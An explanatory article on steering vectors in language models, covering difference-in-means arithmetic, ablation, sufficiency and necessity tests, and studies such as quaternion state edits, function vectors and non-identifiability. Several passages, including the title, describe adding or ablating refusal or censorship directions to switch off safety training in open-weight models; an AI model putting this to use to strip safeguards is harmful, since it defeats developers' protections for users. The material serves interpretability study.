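# Steering vectors as evidence about a model and as a way round its safety training: what each use shows and where it misleads

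## What is a steering vector, and how is one made?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a language model's internal state while the model is running, to change what it writes. The vector corresponds to some property of text or behaviour, such as a formal style or an interest in weddings. Adding it usually strengthens that property in the output, and subtracting it usually weakens it. Steering leaves the prompt and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) unchanged.

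In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues gave a model the opening "I hate you because", which it continued with an insult. After they added a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate", the model instead continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Steering vectors are made with the same few lines of arithmetic whether researchers are using them in experiments on how models work internally or other people are using them to switch off behaviour that a developer has trained into a model, such as refusing certain requests.

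### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer turning "cat" into token 1777. For each token, the model looks up a long list of numbers, which at first is the same wherever the token occurs. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. By the later layers, "bank" has quite different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

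An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in much of the research on steering, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Such a list is a vector, an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a length and a direction.

Layers do not overwrite one another's results. Each one takes the current vector as its input, computes something from it and adds the outcome back:

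stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. Steering can work despite being so crude because every layer already adds a vector to the stream. When a researcher adds another one halfway through the model, all the later layers take the altered total as their input. Information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

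Steering also assumes that a property such as formality corresponds to something one can find in the activations. Researchers usually call this a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the model's state that activations are thought to represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In practice researchers mostly look for directions, assuming that moving further along a direction means more of the property. Braun reviews the evidence and judges that the strong form of this assumption, that all or nearly all features are directions, is almost certainly false. But enough features come close to being directions for the method to be useful.

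Researchers can find a direction for steering with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, among other methods. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, chosen in advance, from a model's activations without changing them. For example, one could train a probe to tell French text from English text using only the activations at layer 10. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split activations into many candidate features, few of them active at once. The researcher then has to work out what each candidate responds to.

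A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Safety training comes later and teaches it to avoid harmful behaviour and refuse harmful requests. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on example dialogues and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. Adding a steering vector requires access to the model's activations, which a customer who can only exchange text with a company's model does not have.

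### The three operations

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for formal as against informal style. She collects prompts such as "I should be grateful for an early reply" and a contrasting set such as "get back to me soon, yeah?". She runs both sets through the model and records the activation at one chosen layer and token position. Then she averages each set and subtracts. This is the difference in means:

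v = (mean activation on formal prompts) − (mean activation on informal prompts)

Imagine a model whose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. If the formal average is (4, 5, 1) and the informal average is (1, 1, 1), then v = (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.

Averaging over a large set of prompts cancels most of the incidental differences between them, but not those that consistently accompany style. If all the formal prompts happened to be about banking, v would partly represent banking too. Many researchers therefore write prompts in matched pairs that differ as little as possible apart from style. Subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages.

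Dividing v by its length gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of an activation x along v is x·u, the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and it shows where x lies along v. This component is 6.4 for the formal average and 1.4 for the informal average. The gap between them is 5, the length of v, which is how much the activations for ordinary formal and informal prompts differ on average.

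Now take a new activation x = (2, 1, 3). Its component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, close to the informal average. Steering by addition means replacing x with

x + αv

where α is a number that sets the strength. With α = 1 the activation becomes (5, 5, 3) and its component rises to 7, slightly above the formal average. With α = −1 it becomes (−1, −3, 3), with a component of −3. Researchers often add the same vector at every token the model generates. In that form it acts as a constant term in the network, and so resembles a small fine-tuning update.

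Ablation removes the component along the direction altogether:

x − (x·u)u

Here that means subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from (2, 1, 3), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). The component along v is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The third number has not changed, because v's third number is 0.

| Operation on x = (2, 1, 3) | Result | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 |
| Addition, α = 1 | (5, 5, 3) | 7 |
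| Addition, α = −1 | (−1, −3, 3) | −3 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 |
| Addition, α = 10 | (32, 41, 3) | 52 |
| Adding an unrelated vector (0, 0, 5) | (2, 1, 8) | 2 |

Ablation differs from negative steering, though people sometimes confuse the two. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's entire component along the direction, which is 2 for this activation and 6.4 for the formal average. Afterwards, formal and informal activations no longer differ along this direction. Their component is now zero, not the informal average of 1.4. A later layer can also write the component back into the stream, so ablation at one layer only guarantees that the component is absent at that point.

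The row for α = 10 shows how easily an intervention can push an activation outside the model's normal range. The added vector is 10 × (3, 4, 0) = (30, 40, 0), which has length 50. This is ten times the natural difference, and it gives the activation a component about eight times that of the average formal prompt. Braun suggests that shifts this large can give the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, resulting in incoherent text. A reported strength is hard to interpret without the length of the vector. Some researchers first scale v to length 1, in which case the natural difference in this example would correspond to α = 5.

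The last row is a control. The vector (0, 0, 5) is as long as v but points in a different direction, and it leaves the style component at 2. If adding it also made the output formal, v's effect would be very unlikely to come from its direction. Real experiments often use random directions as controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, scales random vectors to the length of the steering vector.

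### Where the technique came from

Researchers were doing arithmetic on meanings before today's language models existed. In 2013 researchers working on word2vec, a method for turning single words into vectors, found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A few years later others shifted the internal state of image generators along a direction that corresponded to smiles. By 2022 researchers were steering language models by adding vectors, but they had to run gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to find each one.

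Turner and colleagues made steering vectors without the search. Their method, Activation Addition, takes a single pair of prompts, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations in later runs. They tested a wedding vector on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect was smaller for other topics. With single-word vectors at a strength of 2, relevance to the target topic rose by 5 to 20%, except for "art".

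Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues placed steering within a broader programme in *Representation Engineering*. They distinguished reading (locating a concept in the activations) from control (changing the activations to alter behaviour). To find a direction, they mostly took the differences between paired activations and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. They also warned that a direction that is good for reading a concept may be poor for controlling it.

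In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues returned to the plain difference in means but used hundreds of pairs where Turner and colleagues had used one. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question, ending once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. A question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the first answer counting as short-sighted. They recorded activations at the answer letter, averaged the differences, and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tried every layer, and layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model.

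The effects were often moderate. On held-out questions about short-sighted rewards, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the short-sighted answer an average probability of 0.49. Adding the vector once raised this to 0.66, and subtracting it once lowered it to 0.44. Steering also changed free text. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model called it a great idea with a sycophancy vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted. Larger multipliers made the writing worse, so Panickssery and colleagues used only a limited range of them.

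The recipe has hardly changed since. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear precisely why these methods work, and they propose an explanation based on probability. In their account, examples in a prompt act like evidence for a concept, such as a persona, while a steering vector shifts the concept's starting probability. Their formula predicted a model's answers on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98 across five sets of questions. However, a formula fitted to answers does not identify which later layers respond to the vector, or how.

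### Two uses for the same arithmetic

Suppose a probe can read formality from layer 13. This shows a correlation, but the model might carry the information without using it. A researcher can test whether the model uses it by adding v and checking whether the output becomes more formal, or by ablating the direction and checking whether the model can still write formally on request. A change in the output is evidence that the model uses the information.

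Someone who wants to switch off a trained behaviour in an open-weight model can look for a direction connected with refusal or political censorship and intervene on it, again by addition or ablation. They succeed if the model answers, so it matters little to them whether the direction is the whole mechanism or only part of it. That distinction does matter to a researcher, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way, or a complete way, that a model represents refusal.

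Getting a model to answer questions it used to avoid by steering it does not guarantee that the answers were there all along. Steering adds αv to an activation x, and the model produces its answers in that altered state, so the intervention may have helped shape them rather than merely uncovered them.

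## What can a successful steering experiment show about how a model works?

A probe may detect formality at layer 13 even if the later layers never use that information, just as a spreadsheet can have a column that no formula refers to. But if a researcher adds the formality vector at layer 13, changes nothing else and gets more formal text, then the change in the activation caused the change in the text.

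This is stronger evidence than the probe gives, but it doesn't show how the edit changed the output. The vector may have altered something the model normally uses to set its style, or it may have made formal words more likely by some other route. Telling these apart takes further experiments.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour in cases where the model would not otherwise show it, and necessary if removing (ablating) it stops the behaviour. Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results for the same direction.

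A model might have two separate directions, either of which makes it write formally. Adding either one works, so each is sufficient. Ablating one leaves the other in place and the model still writes formally, so neither is necessary. Another model might write formally only when two directions are active together. Ablating either one stops the behaviour, so each is necessary, but adding just one does nothing. So a direction may play a part even if ablating it doesn't change the behaviour, and the model may not normally rely on a direction even if adding it produces the behaviour.

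Ablating a direction can also damage the model's other abilities. If the model can no longer write coherent sentences, it will also stop writing formal ones, and the researcher will learn very little about formality from that. She therefore needs to check that the rest of the model's behaviour is intact.

In practice, results are usually a matter of degree. Panickssery and colleagues' vector for short-sighted rewards, for example, clearly contributed to the behaviour but was not sufficient to produce it every time.

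An experiment also establishes both properties only for the prompts, layers and strengths it tests. A vector that works on business emails may fail on poems, and a result at strength 1 is weak evidence about strength 10. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked at only one or a few layers and had no clear effect at the others. So a successful experiment supports a claim like "adding this direction at layer 13, at this strength, made the answers to these prompts more formal", which is much narrower than calling the vector "the model's formality direction".

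### Three claims of rising strength

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes three interpretations of a successful edit and gives a test for each.

| Claim | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output effect | Make the edit at the very end of the model | The edit changes the answer |
| Downstream control | Make the edit before later layers and look for a change in behaviour | Later computation responds to the edit |
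| Computational state | Write in a different value, vary the next operation and check the result | The model uses the new value as the proposed variable |

For example, suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5 and the next instruction is "add 4". The right answer is 9, but after a researcher edits an activation, the model answers 11.

The edit may have raised the score of the token "11" directly. Even an edit halfway through the model can do this, since the residual stream can carry the vector to the output without any later layer using it. Or later layers may have responded to the edit in a way that happened to favour 11. The most interesting possibility is that the edit changed the stored total from 5 to 7, and the model then added 4.

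A single answer of 11 doesn't show which of these happened, but the researcher can test this by keeping the edit and changing the instruction to "double it". If the model now has a total of 7, it should answer 14, whereas an edit that only favours "11" will still favour "11". The test works because someone who knows the rule for updating the total can predict what a changed total would lead to under each instruction.

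Most concepts that people steer have no such rule. For example, nobody can say exactly what a model should write next if it is made 20% more formal. So Shih and colleagues built a task where they knew the rule completely.

### Changing a value that the model goes on to use

The task is to track where a sequence of moves leads. In one version, the moves follow the arithmetic of quaternions, a number system with three special units, i, j and k. There are eight possible states: 1, i, j, k and their negatives. Each move multiplies the current state by a unit, and the order of multiplication matters because i × j = k, but j × i = −k.

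If the state starts at 1, the move i takes it to i, and the move j then takes it to j × i = −k. Making the same moves in the opposite order gives i × j = +k. The letter is easier to get right than the sign because it depends only on how many times each move occurs, while the sign requires following the sequence in order. The model was never shown this notation. Its prompts used arbitrary letters for the moves, and it output each state as two tokens, one for the letter and one for the sign.

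Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight model, to write down the state after every move before giving its final answer. Then they edited the activation at the token for the current sign. To estimate the edit, they took the difference in mean activations between states with the same letter and opposite signs, and kept only the part within a 16-dimensional subspace. They added this at layer 12 of the model's 28 layers. Ordinary steering vectors are computed and added in much the same way. The text did not change, so the model's written record still showed the original sign.

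Say the written state is −k and the edit changes the internal sign to plus. What should come next depends on the move:

| Next move | Result from −k, the written state | Result from +k, the edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by i | +j | −j |
| Multiply by j | −i | +i |

If the model uses the edited state, its next sign should be minus after move i and plus after move j. An edit that only pushed the model towards answering "plus" would get the sign right after j but wrong after i.

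The model's next sign agreed with the edited state in 80% of cases, and in 91% in a second version of the task based on the rotations and reflections of a square. For comparison, Shih and colleagues made edits of the same dimension in a random subspace, or in the part of the activation outside the subspace they had identified. Agreement was then about 2%, and the model nearly always continued from the state in the text. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than editing only the identified subspace, so that subspace seems to hold everything at that token that matters for the sign.

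These figures alone do not rule out a pushed answer, because the edit itself might carry the right answer. Two further tests address this. In the move-swap test, the researchers kept the edited state fixed, changed the next move, and looked only at cases where the two moves lead to different signs. They measured how much more often the model gave the sign that fitted the actual move than the one that fitted the alternative. The gap was 0.57 in the quaternion task and 0.68 in the square task. With only two possible signs, a gap of 0.57 means the model followed the actual move about 79% of the time.

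For the other test, they copied in an activation from a different sequence, in which the model really had been in the new state but had then faced a different move. If the activation contained a ready-made next answer, the model might repeat that sequence's continuation. The model followed the current move in 80% of the quaternion cases and 90% of the square cases, and repeated the old continuation in the rest. Copying a single activation worked as well as the edit built from averages, so the result doesn't depend on averaging.

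Shih and colleagues repeated these tests on Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. Agreement with the edited state reached 93% and 94%, and the gaps in the other two tests ranged from 0.84 to 0.89.

#### Readable in every version, used in only one

The experiment also clearly shows that a probe can read information the model doesn't use. Shih and colleagues compared three versions of each model: the original pretrained model, one trained on the same sequences but with only the final answers shown, and one trained to write out every state. At the edited token, a probe could read the sign with 100% accuracy in all three, as expected, since the sign is printed there.

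Only the version that had learned to write out the states continued from the edited value. In Mistral-7B, the other two agreed with the edited value between 44% and 54% of the time, about what guessing between two signs would give. With the random edits, agreement was only 2%, because the fully trained model could do the task and kept to the written state instead of guessing. A researcher with only the probe results would have had no reason to distinguish the three models.

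A probe for the next sign, which the model has to work out, is more informative. In the quaternion task, its accuracy was 54% in the pretrained version and 52% in the version trained on final answers, both close to chance, compared with 97% in the version that wrote out the states. But in the square task, a probe could already read the next sign about 75% of the time in each of the first two versions, and editing the current sign still had no useful effect in either. Shih and colleagues conclude that in this case training enabled the model to compute with information that was already partly readable.

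#### Which connections the edit depends on

The edit shows that changing the value is enough to redirect the next step. To find out what the effect depends on, Shih and colleagues disabled parts of the model one at a time, including individual attention connections between two token positions at a given layer.

In the quaternion task, disabling one connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, and restoring it brought the effect back. Disabling a comparable connection from the letter token did almost no damage. With the layer 22 connection disabled, the model still got roughly 80% of next signs correct on unedited sequences, about as well as before. So the connection was necessary for the edit to work, but apparently not for the task.

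No single connection was so important in the square task. Disabling the strongest one removed 24% of the effect. Disabling a set of four removed 68.7% on average, just below the 70% that the researchers had set in advance as the mark of a strong result, and they report it as partial. For comparison, they disabled 1,000 random sets of four connections. The typical random set removed about a tenth as much as the chosen one, though one removed more. As in the earlier example, several parts contribute, and testing them one by one understates their combined effect.

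Out of 3,584 dimensions in the residual stream, one was enough to carry the sign in the quaternion task, and two in the square task. In the square task, the direction along which the examined activations varied most was not the one the model used, and editing it alone failed. A researcher who tested only that direction would have wrongly concluded that she could not edit the state.

#### How far the result reaches

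In the main tests, the researchers supplied the correct written states up to the edit. They also let the Qwen model write its own states and kept only the runs that were correct up to that point, which were 46% of runs in the quaternion task and 77% in the square task. The result held up well in the square task, where the next sign followed the edit 90% of the time and the final answer 85% of the time. In the quaternion task, the next sign followed the edit 66% of the time, below the researchers' 70% threshold for success, though the final answer still followed it 72% of the time.

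This is very good evidence for the strongest of the three claims, that an edit can change a state which the model then computes with. However, it comes from a small artificial task and from models trained to write that state down. It shows that steering can work this way and provides a test for whether it does. It gives no reason to assume that an arbitrary steering vector would pass, and the ordinary steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tried on translation and verb tense failed weaker tests.

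### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers usually want to know about concepts that are much harder to define than a plus or minus sign. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) observes that language models sometimes act as though they had emotions, for instance by seeming frustrated when they struggle with a task. Anthropic suggests that a model might have internal machinery behind this behavior because training pushes it to act like a character with human-like traits, and because models are known to form general representations of abstract concepts.

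Anthropic's researchers analysed activations inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and identified patterns linked to particular emotions, which they call emotion vectors. These are patterns in the same lists of numbers as any other steering vector, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) describes them as patterns of brain activity. According to InfoQ, the study covers how the model represents emotion concepts and how those representations influence its behaviour.

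The claim about influence is that the vector affects the model's later computation. If adding a vector for an emotion changes how a model goes about a task, then something in that computation responds to the vector. The natural control would be to add random vectors of the same length.

It would take more to show that the model has an emotion-like state and goes on to use it, in the sense of the sign experiment. One could add a vector for calm, then give the model a compliment in one run and an unfair accusation in another. A model in a calm state should respond to each as a calm person would, and the two responses should differ. A vector that only made soothing words more likely would produce similar wording both times. This test would still be looser than the one with signs, because there is no exact rule for what a calm character says when accused, so people would have to judge the answers.

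These tests concern representations of emotion concepts, which a model needs to write a convincing story about a frightened character. They provide no evidence about whether the model feels anything.

### Steering as a change in the model's prior belief

Bigelow and colleagues base their idea that steering shifts a concept's starting probability on Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief with each new piece of evidence. The belief held before seeing the evidence is called the prior.

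Their formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, while positive numbers mean more than 50% and negative numbers less. Their advantage is that in Bayes' rule the prior and the evidence simply add up:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds of the prior + contribution of the evidence

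Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model's belief in a concept, measured in log-odds, is linear in its activations, as it is in a typical probe. Such a probe computes log-odds as w·x + a constant, where x is the activation and w is a fixed list of weights. Adding a steering vector v with strength α replaces x with x + αv, which changes the log-odds by α(w·v). This amount doesn't depend on x, so it is the same for every prompt. If the model's own belief is linear in this way, steering has the same effect as changing the prior, the log-odds before any evidence from the prompt.

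Their full equation, with α again standing for the strength of steering, is

log-odds = b + cα + gN^(1−d)

Here b is the model's starting log-odds for the concept, and c is how strongly the vector acts on it. N is the number of examples in the prompt, g is how much they count, and d makes each additional example count slightly less than the one before.

Suppose the concept is a persona that loves music, and take b = −3, c = 1.5, g = 1 and d = 0.5, so that the last term is the square root of N. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

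| Intervention | Log-odds | Probability of answering in persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 5% |
| Steering at strength 1 | −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 | 18% |
| Four examples | −3 + 2 = −1 | 27% |
| Both | −3 + 1.5 + 2 = 0.5 | 62% |

Steering alone adds about 13 percentage points and the examples alone add about 22, but together they add 57. Their effects add up exactly in log-odds but not in probability, because a given change in log-odds moves the probability only slightly near 0% and 100% and much more near 50%. The formula therefore predicts an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger, with sudden changes in behaviour when a model is already near 50%. It also predicts how many examples it takes to reach 50%. The music persona needs nine without steering, and between two and three with steering at strength 1.

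#### The test

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas that chat models rarely adopt by default, including one that believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. They put up to 128 answered examples in the prompt and varied the steering strength, then fitted the four numbers b, c, g and d to the model's average answers.

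The correlation of 0.98 mentioned earlier comes from predicting the answers at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. The formula also predicted how many examples the model would need before the persona took over, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers found similar patterns with personas that a model adopts more readily, such as one interested in music, and in a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, negative and neutral sentences.

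The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. A vector that simply made the model say "yes" more often would help on one half and hurt on the other, so it could not produce the overall rise. The later layers must therefore be combining the vector's effect with what the statement says, which is evidence for downstream control.

The high correlation doesn't establish that the vector changes a belief which the model then updates. The formula is a sum, so the order of its terms doesn't matter. The model might start from a changed prior and then weigh the examples, or it might weigh the examples first and add the vector's contribution at the end. Both give b + cα + gN^(1−d). In the sign experiment, by contrast, the moves were useful because the effect of the edit depended on what came after it. "Prior" is a fair description of how the steered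 model behaves, but the correlation is not evidence that the network stores one.

The account also describes only averages over many questions, not single answers, and covers only concepts with two sides, such as having or not having a persona. It fails when steering is too strong. In some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the concept nonlinearly, that their method may have produced a poor vector, or that the model may not represent the concept at all.

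## When does a vector change the answer without revealing the mechanism?

The sign experiment relied on a known rule for the next step, which most behaviours lack. But a researcher can still compare the activations under steering with those that occur when the model translates a word or writes politely without it. If a vector works by putting the model into the state it normally reaches by itself, then copying in that state from an unsteered run should work too.

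Shih and colleagues tested two vectors that were very effective at changing the answer. In both cases, the model's own activation did almost nothing at the layer where the vector worked, and the vector did almost nothing when they shrank it to the size of a natural change.

### Steering and the model's own activations

Function vectors make a model carry out a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. To build one, the researchers wrote prompts with ten examples of the task, such as dog → perro and cat → gato, followed by a new word. They also made shuffled versions with the same words but wrong pairs, such as dog → gato, which no longer demonstrate translation. Then they looked for the attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention part) whose outputs did most to restore the right answer on shuffled prompts. The function vector is the average output of these heads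 at the last token of 45 correct prompts.

One vector put verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and the other translated words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. For each, the researchers first picked a layer and a strength at which steering worked well, then ran their tests on 64 new prompts. They changed only the last token of a shuffled prompt, and they tried five kinds of intervention:

- copying in the activation from the matching correct prompt, at the chosen layer and at every later one
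- copying it in at the chosen layer only
- adding the function vector at full strength
- adding the function vector at natural scale, meaning the length of the difference between the correct and shuffled activations
- adding other directions of the same length as the full-strength function vector

The score uses the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong alternative. This margin rises when an intervention helps.

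score = average rise in the margin ÷ average rise from copying at every layer

A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means as much improvement as copying at every layer. Copying at every layer made the right answer win on all 64 prompts in both models.

| Intervention on the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation at every layer from the chosen one on | 1 | 1 |
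| Copy it at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference for the same prompt, stretched to full strength | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference from other prompts, stretched | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

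In Qwen, the full-strength vector multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 11. Copying in the natural activation at the same layer raised those odds by about 6%.

The full-strength vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Dividing Qwen's score of 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, which is what the researchers measured at natural scale. So Qwen's response was roughly proportional to the vector's length, with no sign that later layers used a natural-sized version of the vector to produce the past tense.

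The same-size controls gave different results in the two models. In Llama, only the Spanish vector clearly helped, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, the function vector for another task did about as well as the one for the past tense. Someone who had compared the Qwen vector only with a random direction would probably have wrongly concluded that it was specific to the past tense.

These tests cover one task and one layer per model, both chosen by the researchers because steering worked there. The task, layer and strength all differ between the models, so the contrast in specificity may have nothing to do with whether the model is Qwen or Llama. The one-layer copy also leaves the shuffled examples at the earlier tokens, where later layers can still attend to them. Its failure shows that the natural activation at that spot isn't enough. The model may well have a natural state for the task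 elsewhere, spread over several tokens or built up in later layers.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector starts a computation that then continues without it. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. The answer still depended on the added vector even after several layers had processed it.

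A function vector can imitate the effect of the state edit from the quaternion task. One such vector produced the intended next sign on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the edit. But at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the sign, so it did not write the new sign there directly. These measurements can't rule out that later layers converted the rest of the vector into a change of sign.

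### Why many vectors can have the same effect

Researchers can't determine from the output which vector they have found. Suppose, for example, that everything after layer 13 depends on the activation x only through w·x, where w = (1, 1, 0). Later layers then use the sum of the first two numbers in x and ignore the third. Adding a vector v at strength α changes w·x by α(w·v), so v affects the output only through w·v.

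The table takes x = (3, 1, 4), so that w·x starts at 4.

| Vector v | w·v | w·x after adding v | w·x after ablating v's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 5) | 2 | 6 | 2.2 |

The three vectors point in quite different directions, but adding any one of them has the same effect as adding either of the others, whatever the prompt or strength. Most of (1, 1, 5) has no effect on the output. If the third number tracked whether a text is about banking, a researcher inspecting the vector might wrongly conclude that banking contributed to its effect.

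Ablating the three directions does give different results, because the effect depends on how much of each direction the activation already contains, so it is worth running both tests. But this difference doesn't make any of the three "the model's direction", since later layers use the sum of the first two numbers.

A real model produces a score for every possible next token, so a single w becomes a large table of numbers, the Jacobian J. It records how much each score changes when one changes each number in the activation slightly. For a small edit,

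change in scores ≈ αJv

If some direction v₀ has no effect on any score, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector therefore doesn't change the result. Directions like v₀ make up the null space of J, whose dimension is the number of entries in the activation minus the number of independent directions that affect the scores.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to prove that infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given steering vector. The proof covers only edits small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. It also assumes that some direction has no effect on any prompt, even though J changes from one prompt to the next.

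Whether real models have such directions is an empirical question. There are more possible tokens than numbers in an activation, so J could have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and found that they varied appreciably in only about 60 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 4,096 dimensions. However, 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions in a model of any size. More importantly, the directions in which activations vary may not be the ones later layers respond to, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check this.

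They also tested the claim on the models' outputs. For five traits, including formality and politeness, they built difference-in-means vectors for Llama and for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, added a random direction at right angles to each vector, and had classifiers score the text. They report the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Cohen's d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they count an effect as negligible.

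The random direction had length 1 in this test, which is a small change if the steering vector is much longer. Another test used a random direction as long as the steering vector and measured the next-token scores directly. Adding this direction moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as steering had. A classifier may have rated the text as equally formal even though the outputs differed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was smaller than the gap between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one, at 0.47 to 0.73 times its size. Geometry explains some of the difference. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart, so a model equally sensitive in all directions would give a ratio of about 0.71. The Qwen ratios are all close to that, between 0.67 and 0.73. Only the Llama ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that the added directions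 mattered less than their length would imply.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference in means with a vector from principal component analysis of the same activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Cohen's d between the resulting scores stayed at or below about 0.25. A small d is informative only where both vectors move the scores appreciably, since two vectors that did nothing would also produce similar scores. In a test with different kinds of prompts, however, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but extra noise should normally make d smaller, because d is divided by the spread of the scores.

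The algebra is sound, and it means that a change in behaviour cannot identify a unique internal direction. The experiments support a weaker claim than full equivalence, namely that quite different vectors can get similar classifier scores while changing the model's outputs in different ways.

### When an edit opens an unused pathway

Later layers might respond strongly to a change along a direction in which activations hardly vary. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a direction can mislead a researcher looking for where a model stores a piece of information.

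A simple example is a network that copies its input. Given a number x, it computes three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden number is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the network is running on the input 1, with hidden numbers h = (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants it to behave as though the input were 5. On 5, its hidden numbers would be (5, 0, 5). If she copies over the third number from that run, she gets (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

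Now suppose she copies only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. That component is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second. Raising the first run's component to match the second's adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third number hasn't changed. The disconnected number supplied the difference between the two runs, and the edit used that difference to change the dormant number. She therefore gets the behaviour she wanted by a route that the network never normally uses.

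Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second, and had located the parts that pass this information on. A feed-forward layer between those parts seemed to contribute almost nothing. The researchers searched numerically for two directions that would reverse the model's preference between the names, one in that layer and one in the residual stream.

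| Part copied from the other run | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
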